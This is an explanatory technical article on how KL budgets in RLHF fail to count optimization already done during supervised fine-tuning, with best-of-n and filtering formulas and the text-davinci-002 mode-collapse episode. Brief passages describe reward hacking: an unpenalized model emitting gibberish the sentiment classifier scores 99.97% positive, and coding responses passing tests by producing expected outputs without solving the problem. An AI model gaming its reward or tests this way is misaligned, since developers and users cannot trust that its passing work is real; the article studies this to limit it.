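# Uncounted optimization in supervised fine-tuned reference models

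## The KL budget and the model it is measured from

Developers of large language models often finish training by optimizing the model for a score, such as a learned estimate of how much people will like a response or the result of an automatic test. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. Heavy optimization can keep raising the score while the responses get worse, so developers usually limit how far the model may move from a fixed starting model, called the reference model. They measure this movement as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and call the permitted amount a KL budget.

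Most reference models have already had supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and people or programs have usually picked those examples for qualities similar to those the proxy measures. In that case, part of the optimization happened during fine-tuning, and the KL budget doesn't count it.

### From base model to trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) sets up the training problem in terms of this distribution.

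Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, books and other text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with a list of similar questions about other countries. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss function but trains on prompts paired with chosen responses, and the resulting model answers "Paris".

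Next, human raters compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices. The reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a rater would prefer one response to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

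This order became the standard recipe after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Recipes have since grown longer and SFT sets much larger. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, starts with about a million SFT examples, most of them text from finished models such as GPT-4o.

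### Measuring movement in nats

The KL divergence of a model π from a reference π_ref is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken over responses that π itself writes:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference gives four answers a probability of one quarter each, and training moves all of the probability onto one of them. That answer is now four times as likely, so the KL divergence from the reference is log 4 = 1.39 nats. If training had split the probability evenly between two of the four, the divergence would be log 2 = 0.69 nats. In general, keeping only the responses in some set gives a KL divergence of minus the log of the set's original probability, so keeping a set that turns up once in a hundred draws gives 4.6 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this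 rule to interpret KL as an amount of optimization.

Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. The divergence is not a true distance, because it is not symmetric. In the example with one surviving answer, computing it from the reference's side gives infinity, because the trained model can no longer produce three answers that the reference still produces. Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers sample some from the trained model, compute their log-probabilities under both models and average the differences.

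Published KL figures can be large. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to summarize Reddit posts. The larger of the two final models had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its reference, so its summaries were, in geometric mean, about 1.2 million times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. For a summary of 48 tokens, the length limit for the task, that is a factor of about 1.3 per token.

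### The penalty and the budget

The usual training objective subtracts the divergence from the expected reward r:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β works as a price. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as what the model pays for making responses more probable that were unlikely under the reference. If training could solve the problem exactly, the best model would be

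π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the earlier example of four equally likely answers, suppose one answer scores 1, the rest score 0, and β is 0.5. The favored answer gets a weight of e² = 7.39 against 1 for each of the others, so its probability rises from 25% to 71%, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.47 nats. As β falls towards zero, the probability approaches 100% and the divergence approaches 1.39 nats. In practice, training only approximates this solution. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their models with the estimated optimum for a reward they knew exactly, a significant gap remained after two million sampled responses.

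The tilting formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. If SFT has doubled the odds of one response against another, the odds in the final model are also twice what they would otherwise have been, at any β.

A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of divergence but does not determine the total divergence. In the summarization work, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised one model's divergence from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19.0. Runs with the same β can also end at quite different divergences, depending on the random seed. For that reason, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during some runs to reach a target divergence, which they set at 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive-sounding text. Those targets are literal KL budgets, but the term also applies more loosely to any accounting of how much divergence a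 training run uses.

### Why a limit should help

A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, most of them written by the reference model or by models close to it. Its scores are informative on similar text but can be far off elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single style of output and keeps its responses near those the reward model was trained on.

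When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the model answered every prompt with nearly the same string of repeated words, including "easily" and "instantly". The sentiment classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. As the penalty is weakened, the failure develops gradually. In the summarization work, human labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization, then liked them less as it continued, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labelers' preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) charted the same rise and fall, using a larger "gold" reward model as a proxy for true quality.

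Some arithmetic shows how much protection a limit gives. Let the proxy be badly wrong on a set of responses that has probability q under the reference. If training raises the set's probability to p, the divergence is at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If q is one in a million, moving entirely onto the bad set requires 13.8 nats. A budget of 1 nat limits the bad set to about 9.5% of responses, and a budget of 5 nats limits it to about 41%. These are upper limits, and training may never reach the bad set. But the larger summarization model's 14 nats would have been enough for the whole move. A KL budget protects against these errors when the budget is small and the errors are rare under the reference, but the protection weakens quickly otherwise.

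*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats KL control as a last resort because limiting the policy's movement limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting the proxy. Some recent training runs omit the KL penalty, including those by the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams cited in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Without the penalty, KL divergence can still measure how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues used it only for this purpose in nearly all of their RL runs, with the penalty set to zero.

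### Where the count starts

Every figure so far depends on the choice of π_ref, which varies in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses a pretrained model as π_ref in its objective. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the SFT model and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of RL.

A reference model called "pretrained" may already differ from the original pretrained model. For their two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, then sharpened its distribution to make likely tokens even more likely. They measured KL from the sharpened model. Neither step used the reward, so they changed the model without selecting for the proxy.

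Other reference models were shaped more directly by selection for reward. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out data, then penalized divergence from it. They trained that model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although validation loss began to worsen after one, because the extra passes improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. The summarization project fine-tuned its reference on 123,169 Reddit posts out of about three million, after filtering by forum and summary length. The reward model later scored the discarded summaries lower on average, by a margin implying that they were about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, so the filter had selected for reward even though it did not use a reward model.

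Suppose the responses that the proxy scores badly wrong have probability one in a million under the base model, and SFT on selected examples raises this to one in a thousand. Producing only these responses then requires a divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model instead of 13.8, and with a budget of 1 nat the policy can produce them about 22% of the time instead of 9.5%. The reported divergence at the start of RL is zero either way. The reward in Gao and colleagues' charts also starts from zero, because they shifted every reward model's scores so that the SFT model averages 0.

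Selection enters the reference by three routes:

- Developers sample several responses to each prompt from a model, keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n, which moves the distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n nats) or those that pass a test, and fine-tune on what they kept.
- Raters read responses that a model has written, and only those they approve go into the SFT set.
- People write the demonstrations themselves, under instructions and quality checks that favor much the same qualities as the later reward model.

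### Four divergences

KL accounting here involves three models: the base model π_base, the reference π_ref and the final model π. The reported divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the number papers usually give. The total divergence is KL(π‖π_base), and the uncounted divergence is the total minus the reported divergence. The reference divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_base), is how far the reference had moved from the base model before RL began.

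It would be natural to expect the uncounted and reference divergences to be equal, and in general they are not. In the subtraction the terms in log π cancel, which leaves

uncounted divergence = E_{y∼π}[log π_ref(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)]

The reference divergence averages the same log ratio over responses from the reference model, while the uncounted divergence averages it over responses from the final model. RL has changed how likely the final model is to give each response.

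For example, suppose the base model gives answers A, B, C and D with probability 1/4 each, and SFT raises A to 1/2 and lowers the other three to 1/6 each. RL then produces a model that always gives the same answer, either A or D.

| Divergence, in nats | Final model always answers A | Final model always answers D |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| Total | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Uncounted | 0.69 | −0.41 |
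| Reference | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When RL pushes further in the direction SFT took, the final model favors responses that SFT had already made more probable, and the uncounted divergence is well above the reference divergence, here nearly five times as large. When RL reverses SFT, the uncounted divergence is negative, and the reported figure is larger than the final model's divergence from the base model. Which case applies depends on whether the SFT data and the reward favor the same responses. If developers chose the SFT data using the proxy, or something that agrees with it, the column for answer A is the better guide.

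Uncounted divergence is also only a rough measure of uncounted optimization. SFT teaches a model to answer in a chat format, stop when it has finished and keep a certain tone, all of which adds divergence whether or not anyone selected the examples for quality. Gao and colleagues warn that a change unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add little divergence. They also found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result. A nat of divergence from selecting SFT data may therefore raise the proxy score by a different amount than a nat from RL.

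## What selecting samples by score costs in KL

When developers build an SFT set by best-of-n sampling, the selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, even though selection doesn't change the model's weights. If responses are long and scores are finely graded, the KL divergence between the two distributions depends almost entirely on the number of samples, n, so anyone who knows n can calculate the divergence without access to the model or the proxy.

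### The best-of-n formula

We consider a single prompt and assume that scores vary continuously and no two responses tie. F(y) is the percentile of response y, the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than y. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so it picks the same winner from percentiles as from raw scores. Percentiles are easier to work with because, for samples from the original model, they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of raw scores.

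The winner's percentile is below u only if all n samples fall below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's percentile a density of n·u^(n−1), while an ordinary sample's percentile has a density of 1 everywhere. The same ratio holds for the responses themselves. Writing π for the original model and π_n for the distribution of winners,

π_n(y | x) / π(y | x) = n · F(y)^(n−1)

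a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states as a lemma. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over the winners, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log F]. Integrating log u against the density n·u^(n−1) gives E[log F] = −1/n, and therefore

KL(π_n‖π) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL in nats | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
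| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 96.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

Each doubling of n adds slightly less than 0.69 nats. The formula also implies that reaching a divergence of K nats takes about e^(K+1) samples per prompt. Matching the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted for one task would take about 1,100 samples, and matching the larger summarization model's 14 nats would take more than three million. One round of best-of-n selection therefore adds little KL divergence compared with many RL runs, although developers can select more than once.

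Stiennon and colleagues used the formula in 2020 to put best-of-n and RL on the same scale, with values from 1.2 nats for best-of-8 to 5.2 nats for best-of-512. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained the formula in a 2022 article for OpenAI and added the condition that no single response may have substantial probability. They also noted that reaching 10 nats takes 60,000 samples, and that 10 nats is roughly as far as their RL runs on tasks such as summarization could go before true quality began to fall.

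The formula covers only the choice among the samples. Stiennon and colleagues drew their candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely before any selection. Suppose the model chooses at each step between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Sampling at temperature 0.7 changes these to 88% and 12%, a KL divergence of 0.022 nats per token, or about 1 nat over a 48-token summary. That is close to the KL from best-of-8 selection. Real summaries mix more and less certain tokens, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but an estimate of how far selected samples lie from the original model needs to include the sampling settings.

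### A limit on how much likelier a response can become

The ratio n·F^(n−1) cannot exceed n, because the percentile F cannot exceed 1. Best-of-16 makes the very best responses 16 times more likely and everything below about the 83rd percentile less likely. A response at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The limit of n also holds even if the scores aren't continuous. A response can win only if it appears at least once among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability.

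Best-of-16 selection limits rare responses much more tightly than its KL of 1.84 nats alone would. If wrongly scored responses have a combined probability of one in a million, selection raises their share to at most 16 in a million, even if they all get the highest scores. A KL budget of 1.84 nats would allow a share of about 17%. The 16-in-a-million limit applies to the selected samples, and a model trained to copy them may not stay exactly within it.

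### When the formula is too high

Researchers used the formula as an exact result until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the answer scoring 0 only if all n samples score 0, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with that probability, so it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

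| n | Formula, in nats | True KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

Once the sampler finds the good answer almost every time, further samples cannot change the result, while the formula keeps rising without limit.

The bound can be pictured on a line from 0 to 1, where each response has a segment as wide as its probability and the segments are ordered from worst response to best. Ordinary sampling picks a random point on the line and returns the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the response for the rightmost. The KL divergence between the rightmost of n points and a single point is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Returning only the response discards the point's position inside its segment, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between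 best-of-n and ordinary sampling is at most this value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this principle, called the data processing inequality, to prove the bound and extends the bound to proxies that give different responses the same score. The formula is exact when scores are continuous and each score belongs to only one response, because no information is lost.

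Mroueh's argument also bounds other measures of the change. Best-of-16 moves at most 78% of the probability from some responses to others. The Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL and can give more weight to the largest ratios. As that weight increases, their bound approaches log n, consistent with the limit of n on any single ratio.

The formula's error depends on δ, the probability of the most likely response. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is much less than 1. For best-of-16, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. This condition is cautious, because in their calculations for sets of equally likely responses, the formula stayed close to the true divergence as long as n was far below the number of responses.

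A paragraph of free text easily meets the condition. If each token in a 48-token text had a probability of one half, the text would have a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁵. Short factual answers often fail the condition. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on four hand-picked prompts with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula gave values that were clearly too high even at about 20 samples. Using log n − (n − 1)/n for every prompt therefore overstates the average KL for SFT sets that mix essays with one-word answers.

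For cases like these they propose an estimate that uses only n and the original model's probability ε of the winning response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

A developer computes this expression for each winner and averages the results. If ε is tiny, the expression reduces to the usual formula. If ε is large enough for the same response to appear repeatedly, it approaches log(1/ε), the KL divergence from always giving that response. In the two-answer example with n = 8, the estimate is 0.672 nats, compared with a true value of 0.668 and 1.204 from the usual formula.

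Nobody has proved that the estimate is a safe upper bound. Based on tens of thousands of random numerical trials, Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They prove this for a cruder estimate, log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε), which is almost one nat too high when responses are rare and n is large.

A rare top-scoring response can make either estimate unstable. In one of their examples, the model has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence first levels off near 1.4 nats, when the sampler reliably finds the second-best answer. It rises again only as n nears 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear, eventually reaching 9.2 nats. A small batch of winners may not show this second rise.

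Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the probability that the proxy prefers a best-of-n winner to an ordinary response, counting ties as half. The sampler's n responses and the ordinary one all come from the same model, so without ties each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, and the sampler wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this. The bound is 94.1% for best-of-16, but in the two-answer example the win rate never passes 75%, because the original model already gives the best answer half the time. These win rates come from the proxy's own scores, so they are no evidence that people would prefer the winners.

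### Filters that keep whatever passes

Mathematics and programming tasks often come with an automatic check that gives only a pass or a fail, and developers keep the responses that pass. If a fraction p of the model's responses to a prompt pass, filtering makes each of them 1/p times as likely as before. The rule for keeping a set of responses then gives

KL = log(1/p)

This rule doesn't assume continuous scores or rare responses. A pass rate of 90% gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, 50% gives 0.69 and 2% gives 3.91. The rule also applies to a cut-off on a graded score, so keeping responses in the top tenth gives log 10, or 2.30 nats.

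Developers rarely know p exactly for each prompt, but they can estimate the KL divergence, log(1/p), from the number of attempts. Beirami and colleagues show that when a developer draws responses until one passes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/p) on average. A success on the first attempt contributes 0, and a success on the fourth contributes 1.83. Individual values are noisy, but their average over many prompts estimates the average KL divergence, provided the developer kept sampling until every prompt had a success.

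Taking more samples per prompt does not increase the divergence of a pass/fail filter. Whether the developer samples 10 times or 1,000, each passing response is a random draw from the set of passing responses, so the divergence from the original model is log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. The extra attempts only make it more likely that a hard prompt yields something to keep. If the developer instead uses best-of-n sampling with a pass/fail score and keeps the winner even when it fails, the divergence rises with n towards the filter's value. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts all fail 27% of the time, and the true divergence is 2.26 nats, compared with 3.17 from the best-of-n formula and 3.91 from the filter.

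The published terminology can hide this difference, because many papers say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. In statistics, rejection sampling draws from a target distribution by sampling from another one and accepting each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of its target probability to its sampling probability. If that ratio never exceeds M, the method accepts one draw in M on average. A pass/fail filter is a simple case, with M = 1/p. Readers can't calculate a divergence if they know only that a developer "used rejection sampling". They also need to know whether the developer kept the best response or every passing one, and n in the first case or the pass rates in the second.

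### Hard prompts and the mix of examples

Best-of-n sampling with finely graded scores selects equally strongly on every prompt, while a pass/fail filter selects more strongly on hard prompts, where few responses pass.

Selection also multiplies the effect of a faulty check. Suppose that on every prompt, 0.5% of responses pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, for example by producing the expected outputs without solving the problem. On a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, they make up 1% of the responses that pass. On a harder prompt with a pass rate of 2%, they make up 25%. The filtered samples are also farther from the original model on the harder prompt.

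If developers pool every passing response, hard prompts end up with few examples. Take two prompts with pass rates of 50% and 2%, and sample each the same number of times. The easy prompt then supplies 96% of the pool and the hard one 4%. This shift in the mix of prompts is a change too, but it is a different one from the change in the responses to a given prompt. The chain rule for KL divergence separates them:

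KL of the pool = KL of the prompt mix + average KL of the responses, given the prompt

where the average on the right uses the pool's own mix of prompts. In the example, the shift in the prompt mix contributes 0.53 nats and the responses contribute 0.82. The total of 1.35 nats equals log(1/0.26), because 26% of all the samples passed.

A KL budget covers only the responses, since the developer chooses the prompts. The overall pass rate is therefore the wrong number to use. If the developer keeps one passing response per prompt instead of pooling them all, the mix of prompts does not change, and the average divergence of the responses is 2.30 nats. For a model that must answer both prompts equally often, this figure also applies to the pooled samples, because the passing responses to each prompt have the same distribution under either scheme. Pooling does change how many examples of each prompt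 the fine-tuning data contains, and so how closely a trained model is likely to match the selected responses on hard prompts.

### How close selection comes to the cheapest method

For any target average score, the distribution that reaches it with the least KL is an exponential tilt, whose strength λ corresponds to 1/β in the training objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. Let π_λ be the tilted distribution, r the score and Z the average of exp(λr) under the original model. Then every distribution μ satisfies

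λ · E_μ[r] − KL(μ‖π) = log Z − KL(μ‖π_λ)

The final term is zero only when μ is the tilted distribution π_λ, which is the ideal solution. Any selection method that produces a distribution μ with the same average score as the tilt therefore uses exactly KL(μ‖π_λ) nats more than the tilt does.

The excess depends on which score the comparison uses. If the score is the percentile, best-of-n is almost ideal. For continuous scores, the table compares four methods at an average percentile of 94.1, the level of best-of-16. For each method, the average number of draws per kept response equals the largest factor by which the method raises any response's probability.

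| Method | KL in nats | Average draws, and largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any response in the top 11.8% | 2.140 | 8.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.835 | 16 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 1.833 | 16.9 |
| Exponential tilt | 1.833 | 17.0 |

A simple cut-off adds about 0.3 nats more KL than the other methods, but it needs half as many draws and raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 8.5. A developer worried about rare, badly scored responses might reasonably prefer it.

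*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The winner's percentile u has density (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the exponential shape of the ideal tilt. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that, at the same average percentile, its KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the ideal. Best-of-Poisson also lets a developer vary the strength of selection smoothly, while ordinary best-of-n is limited to whole numbers of samples.

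Best-of-n can look much worse when measured by raw scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three answers that have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-8 reaches an average score of 0.37 with a KL of 1.02 nats, while a tilt reaches the same average with 0.59. Because best-of-8 uses only the ranking of the answers, it gives the middle one 56% of the time, even though that answer scores barely better than the worst. The tilt gives the middle answer only 18% of the time and raises the probability of the highest-scoring answer instead.

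Best-of-n is always an exact exponential tilt of the logarithm of the score's percentile, with λ = n − 1. This follows from setting its density ratio equal to that of a tilt, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* does to find when the two methods coincide. Best-of-n therefore raises the average log percentile with the least possible KL. Whether it also raises the raw score with little KL depends on how the raw score relates to rank.

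Scores with a bell-shaped distribution fall between these cases. Mroueh shows that if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2·KL). Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats, which puts the limit at 1.92σ. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77σ, and an ideal tilt would achieve the same gain with a KL of 1.56 nats.

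Because of the square root, the first nats also raise the proxy score the most. With normal scores and ideal tilting, a gain of 1.77σ requires 1.56 nats, and a second gain of the same size requires another 4.7. When developers select SFT data by the same proxy that they later use for RL, the selection makes the early gains that require little KL, and the KL counted during RL doesn't include them.

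Actual RL training falls well short of the ideal. Gao and colleagues measured how much more KL it uses than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen the same gap at equal average reward, although human labelers judged the two methods' outputs to be similar in quality.

### Softer selection

Several recent methods do not always pick the highest-scoring response. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, its distribution approaches the exponential tilt as n increases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the tilt's KL divergence from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, and that no general result can improve on the 1/n rate.

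That guarantee becomes nearly worthless as selection gets stronger. At λ = 2, about 140 samples bring the limit down to 0.01 nats, but at λ = 17, the value that matches best-of-16 in the table above, it would take about 600 million. *ExpBoN* (2026) describes a variant that selects with exponentially distributed noise and whose distance from the tilt shrinks exponentially in n instead of as 1/n. The variant's divergence from the original model is at most log n.

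Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the cost of soft best-of-n itself. For percentile scores, its KL divergence from the original model is at most

log(n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λ)))

The bound is correctly zero when λ is zero. For very large λ it becomes log n, which is nearly 1 nat above the established formula for best-of-n, and Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose there. It can also be far too high for intermediate values of λ. With 16 samples and λ = 2, the bound is 1.66 nats, but the tilt that soft best-of-n approximates has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The bound can show that soft selection stayed under some limit, but it is a poor estimate of how much selection a dataset has received.

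Aminian and colleagues also tested whether softer selection helps when the proxy is bad. They generated responses to adversarial prompts with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and had another language model judge how harmless the selected responses were. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n produced worse responses as the number of samples became large. Soft best-of-n reduced the damage because it sometimes passed over the response that model scored highest.

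## Demonstrations written or approved by human raters

Developers can also have people grade a model's samples or write the responses. Grading works like a pass/fail filter. When people write the responses, nobody samples from the model, so there is no n or pass rate to put into a formula. A developer can still use the model's loss on the written text to get a lower bound on the divergence.

### Samples with the top grade

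OpenAI trained several of its early instruction-following models partly on samples that people had graded. The method was called Feedback Made Easy, or FeedME, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models for Instruction Controllable Summarization* (2023) preserves OpenAI's description of the method from a web page that no longer exists. FeedME fine-tuned models on responses that people had written and on model responses that labelers had graded 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

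If a share p of the samples gets a 7 and only those are kept, the filtered distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the model that generated the samples. OpenAI does not give p in its description. If p were 5%, the divergence would be 3.0 nats, about the same as for best-of-53 sampling, and if p were 20%, it would be 1.6 nats.

Human grades are noisy, which lowers these figures. Labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, Ouyang and colleagues report, so a response that gets a 7 from one rater may well get a 5 from another. Let a(y) be the probability that response y gets a 7. The filter then multiplies the probability of y by a(y)/p, and

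KL = log(1/p) − E[log(1/a(y))]

where the average runs over the kept responses. The subtracted term is never negative, so log(1/p) is an upper limit. Suppose raters give a 7 half the time to the best tenth of responses and never to the rest. The overall share is still 5%, but the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

These figures measure divergence from the model that wrote the samples, which may not be the base model. Jan Leike, a lead author of the InstructGPT paper, said that FeedME's samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. In that case, the raters were selecting from distributions that earlier fine-tuning had shifted away from the base model's.

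### The text-davinci-002 episode

The behavior of text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, led many users to the wrong conclusion about how OpenAI had trained it. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how little the model's answers varied. When asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 hardly changed text-davinci-002's answers, and raising it to 1.9 turned them into nonsense.

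The essay's original title attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Janus had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned that explanation. Then several sources told janus that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and janus added a correction. OpenAI later confirmed that it had trained the model with FeedME and had used reinforcement learning only for the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

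The episode shows that a model can lose a good deal of diversity without any RL of its own. In janus's tests, the model gave its favorite number between about 10% and 70% of the probability, depending on the prompt. If the base model had spread its answer evenly over all 101 numbers, and the fine-tuned model spread the remainder evenly, the divergence on this one token would be 0.15 to 2.6 nats. The KL measured in an RL run that used text-davinci-002 as its reference would include none of this divergence. Raters also have no obvious reason to prefer 97, so the divergence may not have improved the quality they were grading.

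The cause is still unclear. RL could have contributed indirectly, if RL-trained models wrote some of the samples graded 7 and the fine-tuned model learned their narrow range of answers. Raters may have favored one safe kind of answer. Too many passes over a small dataset could also have made the model overconfident. Fine-tuning one copy of a base model on samples graded 7 and another on ungraded samples from the same source would isolate the effect of the grading.

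A follow-up from the company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003 and found no collapse onto 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the fine-tuned models. The follow-up suggests that RL's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, protects diversity. But in the InstructGPT recipe, the penalty measures divergence from the SFT model, so it would tend to preserve any narrowness that SFT had already caused.

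One reader, who had found text-davinci-003 much more rigid than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, objected that the variety of the next token is the wrong thing to measure. The reader also cited a story janus had heard about an OpenAI model overoptimized for positive sentiment, whose texts always ended up describing a wedding party. Each word in such texts might be hard to predict even though the ending is always the same. Four prompts with one-number answers cannot show whether RL or SFT narrows a model more.

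### A lower bound when people write the responses

Let D be the distribution of responses that a team of writers would give to a prompt x. A model's loss on a response y is −log π(y | x), which is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens. Averaged over the writers' responses, the loss has two parts:

E_{y∼D}[−log π(y | x)] = H(D) + KL(D‖π)

H(D) is the entropy of the writers' responses, a measure of how much they vary. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the probability that the writers would produce a given text. But H(D) is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract the SFT model's loss from the base model's:

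loss(base) − loss(SFT) = KL(D‖π_base) − KL(D‖π_SFT) ≤ KL(D‖π_base)

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The fall in loss is therefore a lower bound on how far the demonstrations lie from the base model.

As an example with invented figures, if responses are 200 tokens long and fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.6 to 1.2 nats per token, the loss on a whole response falls by 80 nats. The demonstrations therefore diverge from the base model by at least 80 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10³⁵ samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

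The bound grows with response length, so a per-response figure is hard to interpret without the number of tokens. InstructGPT's demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by its contractors and 88 tokens for prompts from users. The same fall of 0.4 nats per token would give bounds of 15 and 35 nats per response.

The developer must measure the loss on held-out demonstrations, because a model can memorize the ones it trained on. Any model can take the place of the SFT model in the formula, since KL(D‖π) is never negative. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gives the tightest bound, but developers may train well past it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If the loss in the example had climbed back to 1.45 by the last pass, the final checkpoint would give a bound of only 30 nats, even though the demonstrations had not changed.

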